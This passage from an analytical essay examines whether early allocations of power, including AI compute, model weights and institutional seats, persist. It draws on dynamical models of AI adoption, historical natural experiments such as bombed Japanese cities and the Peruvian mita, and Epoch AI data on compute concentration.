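The coalition model simply assumes a value for $c$. Some recent models of AI adoption derive it from people's incentives. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, consider a population whose members work either alone or with AI. People who rely on AI lose skill, which makes working alone less rewarding. But AI-assisted work also becomes more alike as more people produce it, which makes using AI less rewarding. Suppose that nobody switches at random and that average skill is at the level that goes with the present share $x$ of AI users. The share then changes at a rate proportional to

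$$x(1-x)\,(b_a - b_h + \Gamma x)$$

where $b_a$ is the basic payoff from using AI, $b_h$ is the payoff to a fully skilled person working alone, and $\Gamma$ is the effect of lost skill minus the effect of crowding. This is the coalition model again, with $r = \Gamma$ and $c = (b_h - b_a)/\Gamma$. With payoffs that the authors use, $b_h = 1$, $b_a = 0.6$ and $\Gamma = 0.75$, the boundary is at 53 percent adoption. If AI improves so that $b_a$ is 0.7, the boundary falls to 40 percent. A population with 45 percent adoption would drift back to working alone in the first case and switch entirely to AI in the second.

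If crowding has the stronger effect, $\Gamma$ is negative and, for a suitable range of payoffs, the only stable state is a mixture. The boundary disappears, and the initial share of AI users has no lasting influence. The coalition model behaves the same way if $r$ is negative, like Page's balancing urn. The share then returns to $c$ from either side, and the effect of a ten-point reallocation shrinks to about one point within a decade.

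A temporary change in the rules can have a permanent effect. Frigerio and colleagues also allow a little random switching and slowly vary the payoff from AI. Adoption stays low until the payoff rises to about 0.925, then jumps. When the payoff falls again, adoption stays high until about 0.325. So a subsidy that lifted the payoff from 0.6 to 0.95 for long enough would leave the population dependent on AI even after the subsidy ended and the payoff returned to 0.6.

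Rules can also leave only one possible outcome. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) describes a game between AI firms, users and regulators. The simulations began from 64 states, in which between 20 and 80 percent of each group chose a given strategy. With weak rewards and penalties, all 64 ended in the same non-cooperative outcome. Better balanced incentives allowed a cooperative one.

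*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models human dependence on AI. In the model, when AI capability is below a threshold, people stay as they started, either able and independent or dependent on AI. Above the threshold, ability falls sharply even among people who started out independent. If the AI transition resembled this model, early choices would matter a great deal until AI crossed the threshold, and then stop mattering because only one of the two end states would remain.

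### A map of starting points

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, set out a much larger model in April. In outline, it has the form

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = b - Ax - \nu x^3$$

Here $x$ lists the resources, trust and social legitimacy of every human and AI agent, and each AI's level of development. The term $b$ is outside support, and $\nu$ prevents runaway growth. Self-restraint, governance and penalties for conflict increase the entries of the interaction matrix $A$, and mutual benefit reduces them.

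Chakraborty proves that if $A$ is positive definite, which roughly means that restraint outweighs mutual reinforcement, the system has exactly one resting state and reaches it from every start. The case where the list is a single number shows why. With $b = 0$ and $\nu = 1$, every start goes to 0 if $A = 1$. If $A = -1$, positive starts go to 1 and negative starts go to −1, with 0 as the boundary between them. When reinforcement outweighs restraint, several end states are possible, but the proof does not establish them, and Chakraborty acknowledges that the paper does not fully classify this case.

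Chakraborty simulated a reduced model with four variables: average human viability, the AI developmental state, governance, and conflict. The simulations used 1,225 starting points, combining 35 initial AI levels with 35 initial governance levels. Of these, 52.5 percent ended in coexistence, 40.5 percent in AI domination, and 7.0 percent in "low-benefit lock-in", in which humans and AI stay together but gain little from it. The outcome depended mainly on the initial AI level. Low or moderate levels led to coexistence for most initial governance levels, high levels led to domination, and a narrow band between them led to lock-in.

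In this model, the initial level of governance thus mattered less than the initial level of AI, and less than how governance worked afterwards. The baseline scored 0.991 on an index of coexistence. Removing governance lowered the score to 0.320 and allowed AI to dominate. Very strong governance prevented domination but scored only 0.352, because it also suppressed AI development that would have benefited humans.

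The 40.5 percent is the share of grid points that lead to AI domination, not the probability of it, because the grid counts every point equally although some starting conditions are far more plausible than others. The share also depends on how the grid is drawn. Suppose that domination follows whenever the initial AI level exceeds 0.6. An evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1 then puts 40 percent of its points in the domination basin, and one from 0 to 2 puts 70 percent there. If the grid runs from 0 to 1 but is evenly spaced in the square of the AI level, the share is 64 percent, even though the boundary is in the same place in all three cases. If the real starting level is known to lie between 0.2 and 0.5, the chance of domination is zero.

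Basin stability is a standard measure of the fraction of starting points that lead to an attractor. According to *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016), its meaning depends on a probability distribution of disturbances, which Morr and colleagues build into their definition. Without such a distribution, the fraction describes only how starting points are divided among attractors. Chakraborty presents the simulations as tests of whether the model behaves as the theory predicts, and does not claim that they measure real societies.

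The chosen parameters determine where the boundaries run and how many basins there are. In Chakraborty's parameter sweeps, raising the benefit that humans get from AI from a very low level caused a sharp switch from domination to coexistence, and raising the benefit on the AI side too far brought domination back. The three percentages would therefore differ with other parameter values. Chakraborty does not print the values behind the grid and promises the code for later, so readers cannot yet check how much the percentages would change. Even with a good distribution of starting states, the percentages would be probabilities only for someone certain of the parameters. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020), a study of how the tipping of one part of the climate system can set off others, addresses this problem by sampling the uncertain parameters along with the starting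 states.

In the coalition model, uncertainty about the boundary changes which starting positions are sensitive to reallocation. Suppose the boundary $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A coalition at 0.52 then has a 55 percent chance of winning everything, and taking ten points from it lowers that chance to 30 percent. A coalition at 0.70 is certain to win, but taking ten points from it lowers its chance to 75 percent. When the boundary was known to be at 0.50, the same reallocation made no difference. We can therefore claim confidently that a leader is already beyond reach, or that a small transfer would be decisive, only if we know where the boundary is.

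### When AI moves the boundary

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, published in March, follow a person who repeatedly decides how much work to hand to an AI system. Let $\theta$ be the person's skill and $p$ the share of tasks delegated, both between 0 and 1. AI skill is $\theta_a$. The model has two equations:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\theta\big]$$

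$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\,p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big]$$

The first bracket is the skill gained from practice minus the skill lost through delegation, where $\Delta$ sets the strength of the loss. The second compares the person's errors with the AI's. Delegation grows as long as the AI does better, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly delegation adjusts.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that this system has two attractors, one where the person is fully skilled and delegates nothing, and one where the person has no skill and delegates everything. A single rising curve divides their basins. People who start above the curve, delegating a lot for their level of skill, end up dependent, and people who start below it end up skilled. Both outcomes exist because delegation responds to performance. If delegation is instead fixed at 20 percent, and $\Delta = 2$, everyone's skill settles at 0.67 wherever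 it started.

The boundary passes through the point where the person's skill equals AI skill and

$$p = \frac{1-\theta_a}{1-\theta_a+\Delta\theta_a}$$

With $\Delta = 2$ and an AI of skill 0.5, the point is at skill 0.5 and delegation 0.33. With an AI of skill 0.8, it is at skill 0.8 and delegation 0.11. Someone with skill 0.8 who delegates a fifth of their tasks is on their way to full independence with the weaker AI, because the boundary rises with skill and so is at least 0.33 at their skill level. With the stronger AI, the boundary at that skill level is 0.11, and the same person is on their way to dependence. Huang and Vishnoi show that, in general, a more capable AI never raises the boundary, and that for every starting point inside the range, some level of AI skill puts the boundary exactly there.

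They describe interventions as ways of moving the curve back. One is a penalty on delegated work, which has the same effect in the model as making the AI less skilled. A penalty of 0.21, on the scale of the squared errors, makes an AI of skill 0.8 affect delegation as one of skill 0.5 would, and this returns the person in the example to the independent basin. They found the same two basins when they changed the assumptions about errors, let people learn from AI output, or used several skills instead of one. They checked many of these variants by simulation but did not prove them. They intend the model to capture the general pattern and did not fit it to data. The model covers one person's skill, so applying its lesson to coalitions or states requires a separate argument that power feeds back on itself in a similar way.

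If the boundary moves, a leader can lose a winning position without losing any of its share. Suppose that $c$ in the coalition model rises by one point a year, perhaps because each new generation of AI systems lets smaller rivals achieve more with the same compute. The boundary then overtakes any coalition that starts less than about four points above it. A coalition that starts at 0.52 against a boundary of 0.50 grows for nearly three years and reaches almost 0.53, but by then the boundary has caught up and the coalition's share begins to fall.

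Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue more broadly that a powerful AI system changes what everyone else in a society gains from each course of action, so details such as the timing and scale of its deployment may determine which basin the society settles into. They base this on older threshold models of collective behaviour and do not simulate the effect themselves. They also describe social equilibrium as "a moving target" that societies need not reach. This is a problem for the whole approach, because the usual definitions of attractor and basin assume fixed rules, and Morr and colleagues caution that in most systems with changing rules one has to check case by case whether the concepts still apply. In the coalition model with $r = 1$, a coalition that starts at 0.52 needs about 14 years to reach 0.90. If the rules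 change substantially every five years, its present basin indicates only where it would end up if the rules stopped changing.

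## Historical tests: when a temporary allocation lasts and when it fades

The models above allow for one stable arrangement or several, and only the historical record can show which is more common. Historical cases are useful when something moved people, wealth or authority for reasons unrelated to the later outcome, and then stopped. If the old distribution returns, the disturbance did not cross a boundary. If it does not return after the cause has gone, more than one arrangement was probably stable (the third premise) and the new one sustained itself (the fifth). Decisions that nearly went another way bear on the fourth premise, because they show which reallocations were feasible at the time.

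### Japan's bombed cities

During the Second World War, American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities, most heavily in the last five months. They destroyed almost half of the buildings in those cities, killed about 300,000 people and left 40 percent of the inhabitants homeless. Davis and Weinstein used the bombing as a natural experiment in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002). About 80 percent of the 303 cities in their sample were virtually untouched, often for reasons that had little to do with their economic prospects. Sapporo was largely out of range, and the Americans kept Niigata and Kitakyushu in reserve as possible nuclear targets.

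Their test follows each city's share of the population:

$$s_{it} = \Omega_i + \varepsilon_{it}, \qquad \varepsilon_{i,t+1} = \rho\,\varepsilon_{it} + \nu_{i,t+1}$$

$s_{it}$ is the logarithm of city $i$'s share at time $t$, $\Omega_i$ is its underlying size, $\varepsilon_{it}$ is its deviation from that size, and $\nu$ is a new shock. $\rho$ is the fraction of a shock that survives from one period to the next, so a shock is permanent if $\rho = 1$ and disappears by the next period if $\rho = 0$. Davis and Weinstein estimated $\rho - 1$ by comparing each city's growth from 1947 to 1960 with its growth from 1940 to 1947, using only the part of wartime growth that deaths and destroyed buildings predicted.

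The first estimate was −1.048, where −1 means that the typical city had fully recovered its relative size by 1960. Allowing for growth before the war changed the estimate to −0.759, which leaves about a quarter of the shock in 1960 and implies a half-life of roughly six years. By 1965 it was −1.027, again a full recovery, but with a standard error of 0.163, so as much as 29 percent of the shock could have remained within the usual margin of error. Government money for rebuilding explains little of the recovery, since it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth in Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where growth ranged from 55 to 96 percent.

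Most of the people the bombed cities lost had fled and survived, and they may have gone home afterward. Deaths averaged only 1 percent of the population in the 144 cities with casualties. They were much higher in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8 and 8.5 percent of the inhabitants. Both cities still returned to their earlier growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer than other cities.

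Davis and Weinstein conclude that lasting advantages of place, such as a river, a coast or a plain, largely decide which regions are densely settled. Their longer record supports this: the ranking of Japanese regions by population density in 725 has a correlation of 0.71 with the ranking in 1998, despite feudal rule, two centuries of near isolation and industrialisation in between. An early allocation may therefore last for reasons unrelated to its having come first. Industrialisation did widen the gaps between regions, which fits increasing returns, but mostly in favour of regions that were already dense. In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), Davis and Weinstein examined eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities and again found no support for multiple stable outcomes.

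The recovery is weaker evidence for a single end state than it looks, because a shock can fail to push a system out of one stable state even when others exist. Much that guided rebuilding, including road networks and property rights, also survived the bombing. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* examined Hiroshima block by block and found that the destroyed centre became the main hub of activity again within five years, which the observed advantages of its location do not explain. People may have returned because they expected others to return. In that case those expectations sustained the old centre, and they might have sustained a centre elsewhere too.

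### Germany's air hub

*History and Industry Location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2007 working paper, published in a journal in 2011) studies a shock that had a lasting effect. In 1937 Berlin handled 30.8 percent of Germany's air passengers and Frankfurt 9.5 percent. After the war, the division of Germany left West Berlin surrounded by East Germany. By 1988 West Berlin handled 8.4 percent of West German passengers and Frankfurt 36.5 percent. Germany reunified in 1990, and the next year parliament voted to move itself and most ministries back to Berlin, but the air hub stayed in Frankfurt. Up to 2002, when the data end, Berlin's share fell slightly and Frankfurt's rose slightly.

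Frankfurt had not been an obvious successor, since Cologne, Hamburg and Munich had similar shares before the war. Redding and colleagues think the most likely reason for its rise is that the US military chose it in 1948 as the European terminal of its air transport service. Frankfurt then became the main airport for the Berlin airlift and gained a second runway. This resembles the junctures that Capoccia and Kelemen describe, in which a powerful actor chooses among several workable options, more than a run of small accidents.

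Redding and colleagues tested in several ways whether Frankfurt had become the better location by 1990. Distances to destinations around the world differ too little between German airports to explain Frankfurt's lead. Local demand does not explain it either, because in 2002 about 5.07 million departing passengers came from within 50 kilometres of Berlin's airports and only 4.55 million from within 50 kilometres of Frankfurt's. Frankfurt stood out for its transfer traffic, with 49 percent of its departing passengers changing planes.

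They then compared the gain from moving the hub from Frankfurt to Berlin with the cost. Assuming a generous profit of 10 euros per passenger and a discount rate of 3 percent, an extra 2.5 million passengers a year would be worth about 0.86 billion euros. Berlin's planned new terminal would cost about 2 billion and be at best a third of the size needed to replace Frankfurt. If costs grow in proportion to size, the gain would have to be about seven times as large to cover the cost of the move. An airport has to be built all at once to be useful as a hub, and airlines want to fly where other airlines already fly, so a rival cannot win the traffic gradually.

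The case also shows how large a shock it took to change a country's leading airport. Redding and colleagues studied 16 European countries, many of which had also suffered war and occupation, and only Germany had a different leading airport in 2002 than in 1937. Division lasted more than 40 years, and in the 1980s fewer than one in ten West Germans expected reunification in their lifetime, so airlines and airport owners had good reason to invest as if it were permanent. A division that everyone knew would end after five years might not have changed the leading airport.

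### Forced labour in Peru

Between 1573 and 1812, under a system called the mita, the Spanish government made over 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) compares districts on either side of the mita's boundary. It uses only a stretch in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic make-up are similar on both sides, and where tax and census records from just before 1573 show no difference. If the mita had no lasting effect, living standards should change smoothly across the boundary.

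Dell estimates that household consumption in 2001 was about 25 percent lower in the former mita districts than outside them, and that stunted growth among children was about 6 percentage points more common. She traces the effect through land ownership. Colonial officials restricted large estates inside the boundary because they did not want estate owners competing for scarce mita labour. Estate owners outside it had secure property and political connections, which they used to obtain roads. After independence the Peruvian government abolished communal land ownership in the mita districts without giving peasants enforceable titles, and confiscations and revolts followed. Peru broke up the large estates in the 1970s, but the roads their owners had obtained remain.

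The legacy outlived both the mita and the estates because each stage left something for the next to build on. It did not benefit the Spanish who began it, since the silver deposits had run out by 1812 and Spain lost Peru soon afterwards.

A gap in one year's consumption cannot show whether the legacy is permanent or fading slowly. Suppose the gap, measured in logarithms, halves every 200 years. A 25 percent gap in 2001 would then imply a gap of about 43 percent when the mita ended and about 13 percent in 2201. Dell's evidence that the mita still affected land ownership in 1940 shows that the legacy lasted, but not whether it is permanent.

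### Do the statistics hold up?

Dell's article belongs to a large literature that links present conditions in a place to its distant past. The economist Morgan Kelly has argued, first in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* and then in *Understanding Persistence*, that much of this literature overstates its certainty. In the second paper, he accounted for broad geographical trends in 25 studies from leading journals and found that the estimated effects typically fell by over half.

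Neighbouring places resemble each other, so a thousand villages in one region may contain no more information than a handful of independent observations, but standard formulas often count them as a thousand. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, illustrate this by simulating 250 towns and two unrelated variables, each with similar values in nearby towns. Researchers usually call a result significant when the t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above about 2. Unrelated variables should pass that test about 5 percent of the time, but they passed it in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 8 percent the t-statistic was above 4.

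Conley and Kelly then retested a leading regression from each of 30 studies. They added terms for smooth geographical trends and calculated the uncertainty from a few large clusters of places, usually four, instead of treating each place as independent. Only two of the 30 effects were significant at the 5 percent level, and two more at the 10 percent level. For the mita the p-value was 0.19, so chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in five. Adding three trend terms to Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's study of colonial institutions and modern income cut the estimated effect by more than half.

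If none of the 30 effects existed, chance would still make about 1.5 of them significant at the 5 percent level and three at the 10 percent level. The actual counts, two and four, are hardly higher. But the test is strict, because with four clusters a t-statistic has to exceed 3.2. An effect that an ordinary test would detect four times out of five would pass only about half the time if its standard error stayed the same. Even so, if all 30 effects were real and that strong, about 14 should have passed, so most are probably weaker than the original studies reported, or absent. Conley and Kelly do not claim to have disproved any single study, and think the data cannot show whether these legacies are overwhelming or trivial. If a historical cause varied smoothly across a region, their correction would also remove part of its effect, because it removes smooth trends.

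Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, questions whether the earlier critiques are valid. He accepts that researchers often misattribute effects or try many analyses until one is significant, but concludes that persistence is real and that research should turn to its mechanisms and the conditions under which it breaks down. *Persistence* (2023), a separate review on the website of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, replicated seven papers on persistence between generations and found "moderate evidence" of long-term causal effects. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, value the literature's insights but think some of it has overcorrected for past neglect of history. All three came out before Conley and Kelly's new tests.

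Dell's study offers stronger evidence than most because she compares neighbours across a sharp boundary and documents intermediate steps, such as the distribution of estates in 1689. This makes a lasting effect plausible, but the 25 percent figure deserves much less confidence.

### Permanent seats and the atomic bomb

The United Nations Charter of 1945 gave China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its substantive decisions. The same five seats exist 81 years later, although the UN has grown from 51 members to 193, Germany and Japan have overtaken Britain and France economically, and India has become the most populous country. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan have campaigned together for permanent seats since the mid-2000s, without success.

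The amendment rule explains much of this. Under Article 108, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones, so each of the five can block the loss of its own seat. They have accepted a change that left their own privileges alone. In 1963 the Assembly voted to raise the number of elected seats from six to ten, and all five had ratified the amendment by 1965, although China was the only one of them to vote in favour.

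The seats have also outlasted the governments that first held them. In 1971 the Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic, whose government had been a rebel movement when the Charter was signed, and in 1991 Russia took over the Soviet seat. Neither change required an amendment. In 1944 President Roosevelt suggested a permanent seat for Brazil, which Britain and the Soviet Union opposed, while France, which had just emerged from German occupation, received one. A few officials could have changed an allocation that has lasted eight decades, so the list of permanent members was sensitive in the sense defined earlier. It is much less clear how much a Brazilian veto would have changed the world as a whole.

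Over the same years the United States lost a far greater advantage. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with the bomb until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, had spoken of a lead of up to twenty years, and in July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design that spies had passed on. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and devote enormous labour to the project, but it did not have to repeat the Americans' dead ends because they had already shown that a bomb was possible and which design worked.

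By 1964, Britain, France and China had joined the United States and the Soviet Union in testing nuclear bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a device before 1967. The five that qualified also hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and any amendment to the treaty needs the consent of all of them. Five other countries have built nuclear weapons outside the treaty's rules, though one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its bombs. The American monopoly lasted four years, while the legal status that states later gave to early testers has lasted more than half a century.

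In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, which was less than a year old. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile once the control system worked. No state would be able to use its veto to protect itself from punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and existing weapons destroyed before controls began, and it would not give up the veto. In December 1946 the Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council.

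The plan proposed a very large reallocation of power, but it needed the consent of the country that was behind. A simple calculation shows why that consent was hard to get. Suppose Soviet leaders planned twenty years ahead, and valued a year of nuclear equality at 1 and a year of American monopoly at 0. If they expected to catch up in four years, waiting was worth 16, so they would accept only an agreement worth more than 0.8 a year to them. If they expected to need fifteen years, waiting was worth 5, so they would accept anything worth more than 0.25 a year. American officials who expected a long lead could therefore think an offer generous when Soviet leaders thought it poor. Historians still dispute whether either government expected the plan to succeed. The case shows that a reallocation can be physically possible and formally proposed without being feasible, and that the follower's expected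 catch-up time helps to decide whether it is feasible.

### Which features go with persistence

| Case | What caused the allocation | Later record | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cities | Five months of heavy bombing | Old relative sizes back within 15 to 20 years | Advantages of place, or shared expectations |
| German air hub | Over 40 years of division | Hub still in Frankfurt after reunification | Set-up costs and network benefits |
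| Mita districts | 239 years of forced labour | Probably still poorer in 2001 | Land ownership and roads |
| Security Council seats | One decision in 1945, in force ever since | Same five seats in 2026 | Holders can block amendment |
| American nuclear monopoly | Head start in building the bomb | Ended after four years | Rivals could copy the knowledge |

The allocations that lasted could be undone only if many people acted together or if someone who would lose by the change agreed to it. Airlines could leave Frankfurt only at great cost unless others left too, and nobody can take France's seat on the UN Security Council without France's agreement. In the mita districts, peasants needed secure titles that only the state could provide. The American nuclear monopoly did not last, because the Soviet Union could end it without anyone's consent. Japanese families could likewise return to their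 cities one at a time.

Enforcement matters in a more limited way. Spanish officials enforced the mita strictly, and communities that could not supply enough men had to pay in silver for hired replacements. This kept the system going for 239 years, until 1812, but any later effects needed another mechanism. An allocation that depends on enforcement alone should end when the enforcer loses the means or the motive.

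A competing explanation is the length of the shock. Bombing was brief and its effects faded, while division and forced labour went on for decades or centuries and left lasting marks. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of an indivisible hub from the effect of 40 years of division. If duration matters most, a three-year lead in AI might have little lasting effect, even in an activity with high set-up costs. The Security Council is the best evidence that a short founding period can be enough, but its founders wrote a rule that has applied ever since.

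If these features carry over to AI, some holdings should last longer than others. Model weights are like the design of the bomb, which others can steal or reinvent. Legal authority is like a Security Council seat if its holder can veto changes to the rules. Data centres have high set-up costs, as airports do, but whether they also keep customers and rivals in place depends on how quickly the equipment becomes obsolete.

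### Cases chosen because they lasted

Scholars know about many of these cases because of how they turned out. Suppose that governments create equal numbers of two kinds of arrangement each year, one lasting 5 years and the other 100. On any given day, about 95 percent of the arrangements in force will be the 100-year kind, although only half of those created were. Anyone who looks for examples among arrangements still in force will therefore tend to overestimate how often early decisions last.

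The League of Nations is the natural comparison for the Security Council. Its Council, which first met in 1920, also had permanent members: Britain, France, Italy and Japan. Amending the League's Covenant required ratification by every state on the Council, so each permanent member could block amendments, as permanent members of the Security Council can. This veto did not preserve the arrangement. Germany gained a permanent seat in 1926 and announced its withdrawal in 1933, the same year as Japan. Italy followed in 1937, the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939, and its members dissolved it in 1946. A veto over amendments can stop others from changing the rules but not from leaving or ignoring them. The Security Council's long life must therefore also owe something to the fact that its most powerful members preferred to stay.

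Publication adds a similar bias. Suppose that 10 percent of historical shocks leave a lasting trace, and that researchers publish 80 percent of those cases but only 10 percent of the cases where the effect faded. Then 47 percent of published cases will show a lasting trace. Definitions can also exclude short-lived cases. *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, a Broadstreet blog post, defines historical persistence as causal effects that operate over a decade or more, and the American nuclear monopoly ended too soon to qualify.

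Some designs avoid much of this problem. Davis and Weinstein chose a shock and then followed every city in their sample, whether or not it recovered, so their result is some evidence of how often bombing has a lasting effect on cities. Redding and colleagues chose airports because high set-up costs made it likely that several locations could be stable. Their result shows that a temporary cause can have a lasting effect, but not how often it does. The political cases are even weaker evidence of frequency, since the Security Council is famous for lasting and the nuclear monopoly for ending. They can suggest mechanisms, and a comparison such as the one with the League can test those mechanisms, but they cannot show how probable the fifth premise is.

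A better estimate would start from a list that did not depend on the outcome, such as all international bodies founded with unequal voting rights between 1900 and 1950, and count how many of those allocations survived for fifty years. Even that count could mislead about AI. Outsiders, or members who were free to leave, ended the League and the American monopoly. A single arrangement that covered the whole world and could prevent exit would have neither, so it might last longer than the historical average. No such arrangement has existed, so there is no historical basis for estimating how much longer.

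## Compute and model weights: how long a technical advantage carries forward

Data centres are expensive to build, but the chips inside them make up a smaller share of the world's computing power every year, because companies keep installing more and better chips. An early lead in compute therefore lasts only if it helps its holder get more compute later. Model weights pose a different problem for their holder, because anyone who obtains a copy has the whole model.

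### How quickly old chips stop counting

If the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, doubles every six months, it grows sixteenfold in two years. Someone who owned every AI chip two years ago and has bought none since now owns a sixteenth of the total, or less if some of those chips have failed.

Actual growth has been a little slower. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that total computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In more recent figures from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 over the latest year. The table shows the largest share of future total capacity that all of today's chips combined could make up.

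| Growth of the stock | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 6% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 3.3 times a year | 9% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2.6 times a year | 15% | 5.7% | 0.8% |

OpenAI's own fleet has aged at about this speed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, measured in operations per second. Even if OpenAI kept every chip it had in 2023, those chips would have made up only about a seventeenth of its computing capacity two years later.

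The largest data centres lose their rank just as fast. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1 in Memphis, which the AI developer xAI had built with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that by June 2025 a site Amazon built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had three times as many. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

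Old holdings would keep their importance much longer if growth slowed. Suppose the stock of computing power triples in one year and companies then hold their spending on chips flat. Epoch AI notes that chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the chips in place when spending levelled off would still provide a third of all computing power two years later, compared with a ninth if the stock had kept tripling. So the allocation in place when growth slows may last longest, and the slowdown could come some time after the first very capable systems appear.

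A slowdown in compute growth is plausible. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. It argues that once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their own every year only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

### Who holds compute now

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of them were running. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone has about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little compute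 and rent from cloud companies. The table combines several Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025, and those for Google and Meta are little more than informed guesses.

| Developer | Compute it used (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | About 1.1 to 1.3 million | Amazon, Google |
| Google DeepMind | Probably just under half of Google's 4 to 5 million | Google |
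| Meta's AI laboratory | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Meta |
| xAI | About 0.6 to 0.7 million | Mostly xAI |

These five developers probably used less than half of the compute that was running. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, to AI for images, biology and robotics, and to the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent, and Google DeepMind may have had more.

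No company is close to holding a majority of AI compute, but the United States holds well over half. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up there and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers only large systems, put the two countries at about 75 and 15 percent. China's share may be somewhat higher than such figures suggest, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals. The gap between the two countries' largest sites is wider still. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's newer site and the largest in the world.

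Governments hold little of this computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the share held by governments and universities had fallen. The American government's ability to use the country's 72 percent share therefore depends on its authority over the companies that own the chips.

### What carries a holding forward

If a holder's compute grows $g$-fold each year while the world's stock grows $G$-fold, a starting share $s_0$ becomes

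$$s(t) = s_0\left(\frac{g}{G}\right)^t$$

A holder who buys nothing has $g = 1$, and its share shrinks as in the first table. A holder who buys in step with the industry keeps its share. An early holding therefore affects later ones only if it raises $g$.

In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's stock triples. Their share reaches 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. After that, their stock can hardly grow faster than the world's, because they already use most of the world's compute.

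Reinvestment is the simplest link between early and late holdings, since a developer can sell access to its models and spend the income on more compute. But the income depends on customers, and a smaller developer can win them too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic had about 209,000 H100-equivalents, 54 percent of OpenAI's roughly 384,000. A year later it had between 64 and 75 percent as many as OpenAI, so OpenAI's proportional lead had shrunk. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, and it reportedly doubled its quarterly spending on compute soon after. The rental of Colossus 1 also suggests that customers matter, because a company with many chips may earn more by renting them to a rival with more customers.

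Supply contracts matter most when chips are scarce, as they were in 2026. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, said chip production was limiting the growth of AI computing and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Chip rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year by May. In a shortage, customers who ordered early get chips that later customers cannot buy at a reasonable price. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's four or five biggest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. But a contract for a fixed number of chips loses importance as quickly as chips already owned, and only a claim on a share of the supplier's future output would keep pace as production grows.

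A computing site's power supply stays competitive longer than its chips do. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Each year, the power record grows 2.3 times and the computing record 3.3 times, so each unit of power at the record sites delivers about 1.4 times as much computing as a year earlier. At these rates, an owner who kept a record site's power supply and replaced all its chips after two years would about double its computing capacity, while the record would rise elevenfold. The site would then have 19 percent of the record computing capacity, compared with 9 percent if its owner had kept the old chips.

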